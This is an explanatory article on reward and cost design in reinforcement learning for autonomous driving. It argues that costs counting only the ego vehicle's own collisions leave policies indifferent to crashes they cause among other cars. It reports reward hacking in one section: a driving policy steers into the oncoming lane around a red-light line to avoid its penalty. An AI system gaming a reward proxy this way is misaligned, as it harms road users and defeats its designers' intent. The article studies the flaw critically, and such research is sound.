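# Ego-only collision costs in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

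## How a driving policy learns from rewards and costs

An ego-only collision cost is a numerical penalty that a driving program receives in training when its own vehicle hits something or breaks a traffic rule, but not when only other road users are involved. Researchers commonly use such costs in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. They call the vehicle the program controls the ego vehicle, and the program itself, a learned rule that maps what the vehicle observes to its next action, the policy. An ego-only cost is easy to compute, but it leaves out a crash that the ego vehicle causes between two other cars without touching either. How much that omission matters depends on how training uses costs to shape the policy's behaviour and on how the simulator moves the other cars.

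### The learning loop

The policy trains in a simulator, because learning to drive from scratch takes far more driving and crashing than anyone could allow on real roads. Time advances in small steps, often a tenth of a second. At each step, the policy receives an observation and picks an action. The simulator then updates the world and returns a reward, which is a single number.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used a version small enough to write out. The observation holds the vehicle's own speed and size, the direction and distance of its goal, a flag for whether it is in collision, the positions, headings, speeds and sizes of other vehicles within 50 metres, and up to 200 nearby points of the road. It holds nothing about the past. The action is one of 91 combinations of acceleration (seven values) and steering (thirteen).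 The reward is

$$r = w_{\text{goal}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{goal reached}] - w_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{collided}] - w_{\text{off}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{off the road}],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights are 1 for the goal and 0.75 for each of the two faults.

The policy learns to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write the standard objective as $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the random outcomes that can occur while the policy $\pi$ drives. Cornelisse and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 with ten steps a second, so an event five seconds ahead has about 61% of the weight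 of an immediate one, and an event nine seconds ahead about 40%.

With these values, a collision-free trip that reaches its goal after nine seconds has a return of 0.40. A single penalised collision at the fifth second lowers the return to about −0.05, slightly worse than standing still for the whole trip, which earns 0. The same collision at the eighth second gives a return of about +0.07, which is worse than the collision-free trip but better than standing still. A policy that maximises return will therefore accept a collision penalty whenever the alternatives have lower returns.

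Most driving research improves the policy with "model-free" methods, which learn directly from experience without building a model of how the world responds. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found such methods in more than 80% of around 100 studies that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A typical method trains two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which predicts the return from the current situation. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most of the systems described below, adds clipping to limit how far each update moves the policy.

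The comparison uses only the agent's own rewards, so an event can affect the policy only if it changes those rewards. A crash between two other cars may do this indirectly, by blocking the lane ahead and delaying the ego vehicle's arrival.

### A penalty in the reward, or a cost under a limit

The reward above mixes progress and collisions in one sum. The alternative is to keep two accounts. The reward $r$ then records only how well the trip goes, while a separate cost $c$ records the collisions, and the policy must keep the expected total of the cost at or below a limit $d$:

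$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ is the same kind of discounted sum over costs. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process and trace it to Eitan Altman's work in the late 1990s. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) defines the cost, like the reward, as a function of the current state, the action and the next state. In a driving simulator the state includes every vehicle in the scene, so the cost can depend on any of them unless designers restrict it to the ego vehicle when they define $c$.

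If $c$ is 1 for each collision and there is no discounting, $J_c$ is the expected number of collisions per drive, and $d = 0.01$ allows an average of one collision per hundred drives. This does not guarantee that any particular drive will be collision-free.

The usual way to solve the problem brings the two accounts back together. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as an adjustable price on the cost, and looks for

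$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy. For any fixed $\lambda$, then, the best policy is the one that maximises the return of $r - \lambda c$, which is an ordinary reward with a collision penalty of size $\lambda$. The difference lies in how $\lambda$ gets its value. With a penalty, a designer picks it in advance. With a limit, the training adjusts it by the rule in *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021),

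$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr),$$

where $J_c$ comes from recent episodes and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Take a limit of one collision in a hundred drives and $\eta = 5$. If the last batch had three collisions per hundred, $\lambda$ rises by 0.10. If the next batch has none, it falls by 0.05. In practice the algorithm often trains a second critic that predicts future cost, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so that it can tell which actions are costlier than usual before the collisions arrive. The value at which $\lambda$ settles is informative too: *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) reads a high one as a sign that the agent gives up a lot of reward to keep that cost down.

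A penalty fixes the weight $\lambda$ on each collision and lets the collision rate vary, while a limit fixes the maximum collision rate and lets $\lambda$ vary. Neither changes what $c$ counts. Where $c$ is zero, $\lambda c$ is also zero, however large $\lambda$ grows, so a policy can meet a limit on the ego vehicle's own collisions while collisions among other road users increase.

Recent large driving systems mostly use penalties. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) draw the reward weights at random for each simulated vehicle and feed them to the policy as an extra input. One network thereby learns driving styles from cautious to reckless, and engineers can choose a style afterwards without retraining.

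### What counts as a collision, and what follows

These simulators represent a vehicle as a bounding box, a rectangle with the vehicle's length, width and heading. A collision is an overlap of two boxes. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a simulator from the company Applied Intuition, detects overlaps with the separating-axis test. Two rectangles are apart exactly when their projections onto some line do not overlap. Only four lines need checking, two for each box, parallel to its sides, so the test is fast enough to run on every nearby pair at every step.

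The test returns only a yes or a no for a pair of boxes, with no speed or severity. It is also symmetric, so a car that rams another gets the same result as the car it rams. Assigning fault therefore requires another rule. Boxes also fit some objects badly. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, had trouble with light poles in CARLA because the simulator exposes a pole only as a box that extends over the lane.

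What happens after the overlap is a separate design choice, and it shapes the policy as much as the penalty does. GPUDrive, the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used, offers three settings:

- *Ignore.* The vehicle drives on, and may still reach its goal and collect the reward. Any deterrent has to come from a penalty. Early in training, when the policy acts almost at random, penalties are much more frequent than goals, and the policy can learn to freeze.
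- *Remove.* The vehicle disappears. Even without a penalty this deters, since a vehicle that has vanished cannot reach its goal.
- *Stop.* The vehicle stays where it crashed. This is the closest to reality, and the other vehicles have to learn to drive round the wreck.

Cornelisse and colleagues let a vehicle keep driving after a collision and penalize it for each one. Wu and colleagues penalize each violation and can also stop or remove the vehicle that committed it. Sisask and colleagues end a vehicle's run after a collision only if its sampled collision weight is in the upper half of their range, so vehicles with lower weights receive a small penalty and continue driving.

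The choice of what happens after a collision also matters when only other vehicles crash. In the benchmark from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), any vehicle that collides disappears from the scene, and the episode ends when the ego vehicle reaches its destination, collides or goes off the road. If two other cars hit each other, the ego vehicle can therefore drive through the space where the wreck would have been.

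### How the other cars move

The simplest source of traffic is log replay, in which every other road user repeats the path that a sensor-equipped car once recorded, for example in the nine-second clips of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The paths come from real human driving, but they don't change in response to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle cuts in and brakes, the recorded car behind runs into it, whereas the human driver would have slowed down. The ego vehicle can also never cause a crash between two recorded cars, because their paths are fixed and they did not crash in the recording.

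Rule-based reactive traffic replaces the recording with a formula. The most common one is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000 and which sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

$$\text{acceleration} = a \;-\; a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(s^*/s)^2.$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration from standstill on an empty road, $v_0$ is the desired speed, the exponent $\delta$ sets how acceleration falls as the car nears that speed, and $s^*$ is the gap considered safe at that moment. For a car already at its desired speed, the first two terms cancel, leaving $-a(s^*/s)^2$. If the ego vehicle cuts in and leaves a gap of half $s^*$, the car behind brakes at $4a$. If the gap is a third of $s^*$, it brakes at $9a$, before any cap the simulator puts on braking. The ego vehicle's move can therefore change how hard the cars behind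 it brake, and through them the cars further back, but it can't change how any of them steer because they follow preset paths.

This rule-based traffic may be too easy to drive in. Distelzweig and colleagues describe it as predictable, cooperative and uniform, and warn that a policy can learn its quirks instead of learning to drive. It also causes crashes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined the 187 collisions their policy had in 44,097 test scenes of the simulator Waymax, and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the rule-based cars, such as swerving straight into the ego vehicle. They were judging their own policy's crashes, but their explanation fits a traffic model that looks only at the vehicle in front. Recorded and reactive traffic introduce different distortions, so researchers often use both, and *Waymax* (2023) compares planners against each.

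In self-play, copies of the policy being trained also drive the other vehicles. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), each agent $i$ samples its action from one shared policy, $\mathbf{a}_{i,t} \sim \pi_\phi(\mathbf{o}_{i,t})$, given only its own observation $\mathbf{o}_{i,t}$. Every vehicle is an ego vehicle from its own point of view, has its own goal and reward, and supplies training data. The ego vehicle's action can change anything the others do, because they see it at the next step and may brake, swerve, give way or hit each other.

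If two copies of the policy collide because a third cut in, those two get the penalty and the third gets none. Their shared network learns from the crash, but only about the actions of the two cars that collided.

In self-play, copies of one policy can develop habits that work only with each other, a problem that recorded traffic does not have. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this drift away from human behaviour as a main obstacle to real-world use. Distelzweig and colleagues measured a similar effect. On 1,000 interaction-heavy scenes, their self-play policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among traffic driven by the same kind of policy, 46.7 among Intelligent Driver Model cars and 38.8 among recorded cars. Part of the last drop must occur because recorded cars cannot make room for other vehicles.

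### Driving self-play in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of driving in their simulator Gigaflow, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, though only in Gigaflow itself, with every vehicle set to put safety first. By July 2026, Wu and colleagues had reported 1.3 million agent steps per second on one processor and a score of 94.19 on nuPlan's val14 test, against 93.8 for Gigaflow. Distelzweig and colleagues consider that test so easy that lane following with a collision check nearly solves it. Rowe and colleagues trained from rendered images instead of lists of objects, at 50,000 steps per second. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, added 30 minutes of recorded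 human driving to curb what they call "alien" conventions, and finished training in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own movement model and rewards. Such results are harder to reproduce than they may appear. Sisask and colleagues followed the Gigaflow recipe with smaller networks and much less simulated driving, and reached a driving score of about 30 on CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0 routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

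## Costs that count only the ego vehicle's own collisions and violations

An ego-only cost adds up the faults of one vehicle. In its general form it is

$$c_{\text{ego}} = w_{\text{coll}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{ego vehicle touches something}] + w_{\text{off}}\,\mathbb{I}[\text{it leaves the road}] + \sum_m w_m\,\mathbb{I}[\text{it breaks rule } m],$$

where each weight $w$ is the price of one fault. The weights may vary with the ego vehicle's own speed, so that a fast crash costs more than a slow one, but not with anything that happens between other road users. That gives an exact test. A cost is ego-only if it has the same value in any two drives in which the ego vehicle moves the same way, touches the same things and breaks the same rules.

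An ego-only cost leaves out every collision between two other vehicles. Let $K_{ij}$ be 1 if vehicles $i$ and $j$ collide and 0 otherwise, and let the ego vehicle be number 0. A cost that covered every crash would sum $K_{ij}$ over all pairs, whereas the ego-only cost sums only $K_{01}$, $K_{02}$ and so on. Sisask and colleagues place 32 vehicles under the policy's control in each training scene, which gives 496 pairs, and any one vehicle belongs to 31 of them. Most crashes in the other 465 pairs would have nothing to do with the ego vehicle, but a few might follow directly from something it did, and the cost is zero for those too.

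### Penalties in published systems

The simplest published example is the reward of Cornelisse and colleagues, which applies a fixed penalty of 0.75 for each collision and each departure from the road. It has no terms for traffic rules. Touching a road edge counts as leaving the road, and a scrape at walking pace receives the same penalty as a head-on crash.

Sisask and colleagues make the price rise with speed. Their penalty for a collision with another vehicle is

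$$C_{\text{collision}}\,(1 + 0.1\,v),$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and $C_{\text{collision}}$ is a coefficient that they draw at random between 0 and 1. Hitting the road border follows the same formula with its own coefficient, and crossing a red stop line costs a flat amount, also between 0 and 1. For scale, each waypoint that a vehicle reaches along its route earns 0.25. A vehicle with a coefficient of 0.5 that crashes at 15 m/s (54 km/h) therefore loses 1.25, as much as it earns from five waypoints. In testing, the researchers set the penalty coefficients to the largest values used in training.

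*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) presents a method built around interaction, but its collision term counts only the ego vehicle's collisions. It trains a planner from recorded drives, without a simulator, and tests it on a full-size truck. The method scores candidate paths 3.2 seconds long. If the ego vehicle collides or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area, the path scores −5 and no later reward counts. Otherwise the path is rewarded for progress, scaled down for faults such as speeding, discomfort or a short time to collision. A separate penalty discourages paths that fit badly with what the surrounding vehicles did in the recording. This penalty could rule out some cut-ins, but it measures how unusual the combination of movements is, not whether anyone is harmed.

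*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) gives a steeper formula, $x(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $x$ is a constant and $v$ is the autonomous vehicle's speed at collision. The table shows the penalty for one collision under each formula. Each system has its own reward scale, so the rows are comparable only in how the penalty changes with speed.

| Formula | Ego vehicle standing still | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s |
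|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues: fixed | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Selim and colleagues: fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sisask and colleagues, with coefficient 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed-squared formula in Abouelazm and colleagues, with $x = 1$ | 0.5 | 100.5 | 400.5 |

Both speed-dependent formulas use the ego vehicle's own speed, not the speed of impact. If another car hits the ego vehicle at 20 m/s while the ego vehicle is stopped at a light, the formulas give their lowest collision penalty. This crudely allows for fault, but the penalty does not track how badly anyone is hurt.

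Delavari and colleagues compiled a table of reward terms used in CARLA studies. It lists 72 papers with a collision penalty, 59 with a speed term, 38 with a term for straying from the lane centre and 26 with a reward for reaching the goal. Only nine include a penalty for driving off the road, and seven include one for breaking traffic rules. Delavari and colleagues describe the collision term as a penalty for hitting vehicles, pedestrians or objects. When a collision ends the episode, they define it as the ego vehicle's bounding box meeting another object.

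Some of the rarer terms go slightly beyond the ego vehicle's own collisions and violations. Three papers reward safe or necessary lane changes or penalise unsafe ones, and one scores the time between the ego vehicle leaving a conflict area and another vehicle arriving there. None of the listed terms covers a crash between two other vehicles, or braking that the ego vehicle forces on another driver. However, the review leaves out multi-agent learning, where terms for other drivers would be most likely to appear.

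### Why designers count only the ego vehicle

Cornelisse and colleagues chose their task so that the results would be easy to interpret. Colliding and leaving the road are yes-or-no events, and the human drivers in their dataset almost never did either, so the policy's rates can be compared with human rates near zero.

Contact is also easy to detect, because driving simulators already check for overlapping boxes. Almost any more informative signal is harder to obtain. Abouelazm and colleagues note that some rewards use collision damage, which a simulator can compute but which is extremely difficult to determine on a real road. Penalizing the ego vehicle for a crash between two others is harder still, because the designer must first decide whether the ego vehicle contributed to it.

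Ego-only costs also make training less noisy. A crash usually involves two vehicles, so in a scene of 32, a given vehicle is in about one crash in sixteen. If every vehicle were penalized for every crash, about fifteen in sixteen of its penalties would be for crashes it was not in, and it would have influenced few of those. These penalties would raise and lower the probability of each action almost at random until enough experience averaged them out.

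Noise in the cost signal is a good reason not to penalize each vehicle for every collision and violation, but a weaker reason to count only the ego vehicle's own collisions. A designer could also penalize crashes close behind or beside the ego vehicle and leave out the rest. The noise also matters less as simulation takes less compute.

### Self-play and the crashes of others

Self-play offers a further defence, which training against recorded or rule-based traffic lacks. When copies of the policy drive every vehicle, each copy pays for its own collisions, and together they pay for all of them. If $c_i$ is the number of vehicles that vehicle $i$ collides with, then

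$$\sum_i c_i = 2\sum_{i<j} K_{ij}.$$

Every crash appears in the total exactly twice, once for each vehicle in it, and no crash escapes.

The sum is right, but training does not use it. Methods such as PPO move the shared network roughly in the direction

$$\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k)\,A_k.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid o_k)$ is the direction of change that makes vehicle $k$'s action $a_k$ more likely when it observes $o_k$. The factor $A_k$ is how much better that vehicle's own return was than the critic predicted. To reduce the total number of crashes, the method would have to multiply each vehicle's direction by the sum over all vehicles, $\sum_m A_m$. It leaves out the terms where $m \neq k$, which carry the effect of one vehicle's action on the other vehicles' returns.

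A copy that cuts in is therefore not penalized when the two cars behind it collide, because the crash does not change its own $A_k$. Together, the copies are penalized for every crash between them, but no copy has an incentive to prevent a crash it is not in unless the wreck gets in its way.

The shared network also learns to drive as one of the cars behind. Each copy is sometimes in that position, where it is penalized for its own collisions, so it has reason to keep a gap and brake early. This gives real protection as long as every car has learned the same caution. Cornelisse and colleagues measured collisions for all the vehicles their policy controlled, so their figures would include a crash that one copy provoked between two others. On 10,000 unseen scenes, an average of 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided with anything, so any crashes provoked by a third vehicle must have been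 rare.

But the wrong driver may end up having to avoid the crash. Sisask and colleagues built 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. Copies of their policy drove both cars and never collided, but in 59% of the situations the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have waited. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one situation. The copies had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority, and their rewards did not encourage them to learn it.

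In 49% of the collisions in the same training run, at least one vehicle had a collision coefficient below 0.1. With coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 19% of pairs include such a vehicle. The other vehicle's coefficient made little difference, which Sisask and colleagues suggest may be because one driver can do only so much to avoid a crash. Vehicles with low coefficients drive on after a crash and can crash again, which probably inflates the 49%. Still, the pattern weakens the self-play defence. Every vehicle in effect has a coefficient of zero for a crash between two other cars, and the caution of the cars behind may not be enough to compensate.

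The defence fails altogether when the other vehicles are not copies of the same policy. On a real road, a single copy would drive among humans, and only its own crashes would enter the sum. The same is true in a simulator where a single learning vehicle drives among rule-based cars. Sisask and colleagues tested their policy in such traffic in Waymax and examined 56 failures. In 11% of them, the ego vehicle had moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle had hit it from the side or from behind. They list relying too heavily on the cooperation of others as one likely reason for the policy's weak results. These failures counted because the ego vehicle was hit, but they would not have counted if the other car had braked in time and been hit by a third.

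### The indifference argument

The case against the ego-only cost does not depend on any particular simulator. It runs as follows:

1. Training favours the policy with the higher expected return, after any penalty or price on the cost.
2. The ego-only cost depends only on the ego vehicle's own contacts and violations.
3. There are pairs of drives in which those contacts and violations are the same, but in one of which the ego vehicle's manoeuvre makes two other cars crash.
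4. In some of these pairs, the manoeuvre also gains the ego vehicle something, such as an earlier arrival.

If the first three hold, the two drives have equal costs, so the crash does not affect how they compare. If the fourth also holds, the drive with the crash has a higher return by whatever the manoeuvre gained, and training favours it.

Under the weights and discount factor of Cornelisse and colleagues, arriving after nine seconds is worth 0.405 and arriving after eight and a half is worth 0.426, so a cut-in that saves half a second gains 0.021. If the cut-in came at the fifth second and risked the ego vehicle itself being hit, the discounted collision penalty would be 0.45, and the cut-in would be worthwhile at a risk of up to about 4.6%. Making the penalty ten times larger would lower that limit to about 0.46%. But the penalty does not count a crash between the two cars behind, so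 the cut-in remains worthwhile even if it is certain to cause one, however large the penalty.

The third premise is the most open to doubt in practice. A cut-in tight enough to make two other cars crash often endangers the ego vehicle too, and then the ego-only cost indirectly discourages it. How well this works depends on how closely the risk to the ego vehicle is correlated with the risk to other cars. In the example above, the cost would prevent a cut-in with a 10% risk to the ego vehicle and allow one with a 2% risk, regardless of the danger to the cars behind.

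Many rewards also include terms for things other than contacts. A time-to-collision term can fall when the ego vehicle pulls in close ahead of another vehicle, if the calculation includes vehicles behind the ego vehicle. Selim and colleagues compute time to collision against every object in the recorded scene. Such a term can differ between the two drives, but it responds to the gap next to the ego vehicle, not to the crash further back.

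The first premise needs qualification because training does not always follow the reward alone. Selim and colleagues also train their policy to stay close to recorded human driving, and the 2026 follow-up by Cornelisse, Hunt and others also draws on such recordings. If the recorded drivers seldom cut in dangerously, imitation may discourage the policy from doing so even when the reward does not. That protection comes from the data and weakens as the weight on reward grows.

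With an ego-only cost, training gives the policy no reason to give up even a little reward to avoid crashes between others. This does not mean that the policy seeks out such crashes, since a crash that doesn't help the ego vehicle earns no reward. How much this matters on the road depends on how often a useful manoeuvre coincides with a crash among others.

### What reviews of reward functions found

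The general point about omitted terms predates the large self-play systems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. Failing any of the first four indicates a fault. A reward function fails these if it rewards driving habits instead of outcomes, ranks drives differently than people would, tolerates more risk than people would, or has a loophole that a policy can exploit. The other four are warning signs: missing attributes, redundant attributes, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

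Knox and colleagues' check for missing attributes is a short form of the indifference argument. They take it from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), where leaving something out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their own example is passenger comfort, since a car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake violently. But they also think a driving reward should reflect the interests of pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars.

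An ego-only cost also fails one of Knox and colleagues' stricter checks, which compares the rewards for two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. Almost everyone would prefer a drive that leaves no cars wrecked behind it to an otherwise identical drive that leaves two. An ego-only reward gives both drives the same score, and would score the one with the wrecks higher if it were also quicker. Under their scheme, the omission is therefore a fault, not just a warning sign.

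For nine of the publications, they could compare a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher, even though they counted crashes. They then calculated how often a policy could crash and still score as well as one that never drove. Under all nine rewards, it could crash at least as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Of the ten publications they studied most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. All eight groups that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably.

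The same calculation can be applied to more recent weights. With a reward of 1 for arriving, −0.75 for a crash that ends the trip, and no discounting, driving earns more than staying parked until 57% of trips end in a crash. Cornelisse and colleagues let vehicles drive on after a collision, so a collision loses even less reward, although they are building simulated traffic, not a car for the road. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty might teach a policy early in training never to move, and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

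Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same habits. The simplest and most widely used safety term was still a fixed penalty for any collision, whatever its severity. With that term alone, a drive full of near misses scores the same as a careful one, so they recommend adding a continuous term such as time to collision. Most rewards added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, often without weights that put safety first. All of the publications ignored economic factors such as fuel, and nine ignored comfort. Abouelazm and colleagues knew of no leading reinforcement learning system that used a formal safety model such as Mobileye's responsibility-sensitive safety. They do not mention crashes between other vehicles when they describe what rewards lack.

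Abouelazm and colleagues also doubt that people can apply the eight checks by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They propose building on programs that automatically generate dangerous traffic situations and observing what a policy does in them. Such a program could find crashes among other vehicles, but only if its designers made it search for them. If it searched only for the ego vehicle's accidents, testing would leave out the same crashes as the cost does.

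### Rules that the ego vehicle breaks

Cost terms for the ego vehicle's own rule violations can also fail if the simulator detects a proxy instead of the violation itself. Sisask and colleagues examined two cases in which their policy drove in CARLA after training on a map of Tartu, Estonia.

Their training simulator represents a red light as a red line across the lane entering the intersection, but not across the oncoming lane, and penalizes a vehicle if its bounding box crosses the line. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully inside the intersection, but the training simulator does not. In the remaining 16%, about 18 cases, the policy had steered into the oncoming lane, driven around the end of the red line and entered the intersection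 on red without a penalty. Researchers call this reward hacking, the exploitation of a gap between what a reward measures and what its designers wanted.

The detour may also have been penalized, because the reward includes a small penalty for facing the wrong way along the road. If the simulator measures the angle against the oncoming lane, this penalty is about 0.025 a step at the coefficients used for testing, or 0.5 for two seconds. The penalty for crossing the red line is 1, so the detour would be penalized less unless it took about four seconds or more. The wrong-way penalty is the same whether or not anyone is coming the other way. Sisask and colleagues suggest a further penalty for driving through an intersection on red, whichever lane the car came from. They cannot explain why the policy of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, whose traffic lights and penalties seem to have been very similar,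 hardly ever ran a red light.

Running a stop sign had no penalty. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers treated the lines for both as yield lines and left the policy to learn when to give way. They watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the intersection, or none that the car needed to respond to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

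This is roughly the behaviour one would expect from a policy penalised for collisions but not for failing to stop. It had learned the part of the rule that protected it from collisions, and it usually stopped when another vehicle was approaching. When it misjudged, it was penalised only if the cars collided. Such collisions were rare. Of the 15 collisions with other vehicles across the CARLA tests, two came from failing to yield at a four-way stop.

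The missing penalty is hard to define. A penalty for not stopping would be easy to write, but it would also punish the car for legally rolling past a yield line when there is no one to yield to. A penalty for not yielding would be closer to the purpose of the rule, but Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to determine whether a vehicle yielded. Yielding is harder to detect than a collision, which requires only the positions of two boxes at one moment, because it depends on what the other driver would have done if the ego vehicle had not been there.

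## Crashes a driving agent causes among other vehicles

An induced crash is one between other road users that would not have happened had the ego vehicle acted differently, and in which nothing touches the ego vehicle. The indifference argument depends on such crashes happening, and on some of them resulting from manoeuvres that help the ego vehicle. A cut-in, a lane change into the gap just ahead of another vehicle, can both help the ego vehicle and cause an induced crash.

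Overlapping boxes reveal a crash but not its cause. To find the cause, a simulator has to run the scene again with a different ego action. Let $K_{ij}(a)$ be 1 if vehicles $i$ and $j$ collide when the ego vehicle takes action $a$, and let $a_0$ be a reference action, such as staying in its lane at a steady speed. The ego vehicle is again number 0. A crash between two other vehicles $i$ and $j$ is induced if

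$$K_{ij}(a) = 1, \qquad K_{ij}(a_0) = 0, \qquad K_{0k}(a) = 0 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Both runs must start from the same state and use the same random numbers, so that every other driver is equally attentive in each. Otherwise, a crash that happened by chance could be attributed to the ego vehicle.

Whether the ego vehicle induced a crash depends on the reference action its behavior is compared with. If any alternative action could serve as the reference, the ego vehicle would have "induced" every crash it could have prevented by some odd move, such as slowing down to hold back another driver who was about to run a red light. Using ordinary lane keeping as the reference avoids this problem, but a car on a slip road that is about to end cannot stay in its lane, so someone has to choose a different reference action for it.

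### A cut-in with three cars

The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and moves into a lane where the traffic is doing 30 m/s (108 km/h). It enters 25 m ahead of car F. Car G is following F at a distance of 15 m. The ego vehicle stays at 20 m/s, and the other two respond as follows:

- F's driver takes 1 s to react. In that second F gains 10 m on the ego vehicle, so the gap shrinks to 15 m.
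- F brakes at 6 m/s² and reaches 20 m/s after 1.67 s. It gains another 8.3 m and ends up 6.7 m behind the ego vehicle.
- G's driver brakes equally hard, but starts 1.8 s after F's driver. By then F is already down to 20 m/s, and G is 5.3 m behind it, still doing 30 m/s.
- G hits F 0.67 s later, about three and a half seconds after the cut-in. G is doing 26 m/s and F 20 m/s, so the impact speed is 6 m/s.

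A short formula covers this and similar cases. G repeats F's braking $\tau$ seconds later, so it spends $\tau$ seconds longer at the old speed. If both cars lose the same speed $\Delta v$ at the same rate $b$, G closes a distance of $\Delta v\,\tau$ on F, here 10 × 1.8 = 18 m. It hits F if this is more than the original gap $g$:

$$\Delta v\,\tau > g.$$

The braking rate does not appear in this condition and affects only the impact speed, which is $\sqrt{2b(\Delta v\,\tau - g)}$ if G is already braking and F has finished braking. With a gap of 15 m, G's driver has 1.5 s to start braking.

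| G's delay after F brakes | Distance G would close | Result | Ego-only cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | Gap stays at 15 m | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 10 m | G stops closing 5 m short | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | G just reaches F | 0 |
| 1.8 s | 18 m | G hits F at 6 m/s | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | G hits F at 7.7 m/s | 0 |

In every row, the ego vehicle drives the same way and touches nothing, and it breaks no rule if the lane change was legal. Its cost is therefore zero whether or not the other vehicles crash.

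G's driver was following only half a second behind F, so a fault rule might well put the blame on that driver. The crash still counts as induced, because the definition does not depend on blame. If the ego vehicle had stayed in its lane, F would not have braked and G would not have hit anyone.

The impact also pushes F towards the ego vehicle. If F and G weigh the same and move together after the impact, F's speed rises by 3 m/s in the 1.8 s case. If F's driver brakes again a second later, F gains 3.8 m and does not reach the ego vehicle. If G had hit F at the full 10 m/s without braking, F would have gained about 7 m and touched the ego vehicle, and the ego-only cost would have registered a collision. Simulators that only remove, stop or ignore vehicles after an overlap do not model this push.

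### What training needs to produce the cut-in

The ego vehicle has to gain something from the cut-in. Suppose it comes up behind a lorry doing 15 m/s. If it waits for F and G to go by, it has to slow to 15 m/s for about 3.7 s, assuming that each car is 5 m long. That loses 18 m, or 0.9 s of driving at 20 m/s. Under the weights and discount factor of Cornelisse and colleagues, a trip that takes 9 s with the cut-in returns 0.405, and the same trip with the wait returns 0.369. The cut-in therefore adds 0.036 to the return, whatever happens to F or G.

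The other cars also have to react. If F kept its speed, it would hit the ego vehicle 2.5 s after the cut-in, and the resulting penalty would teach the policy to wait. The manoeuvre is safe for the ego vehicle only because F's driver brakes hard.

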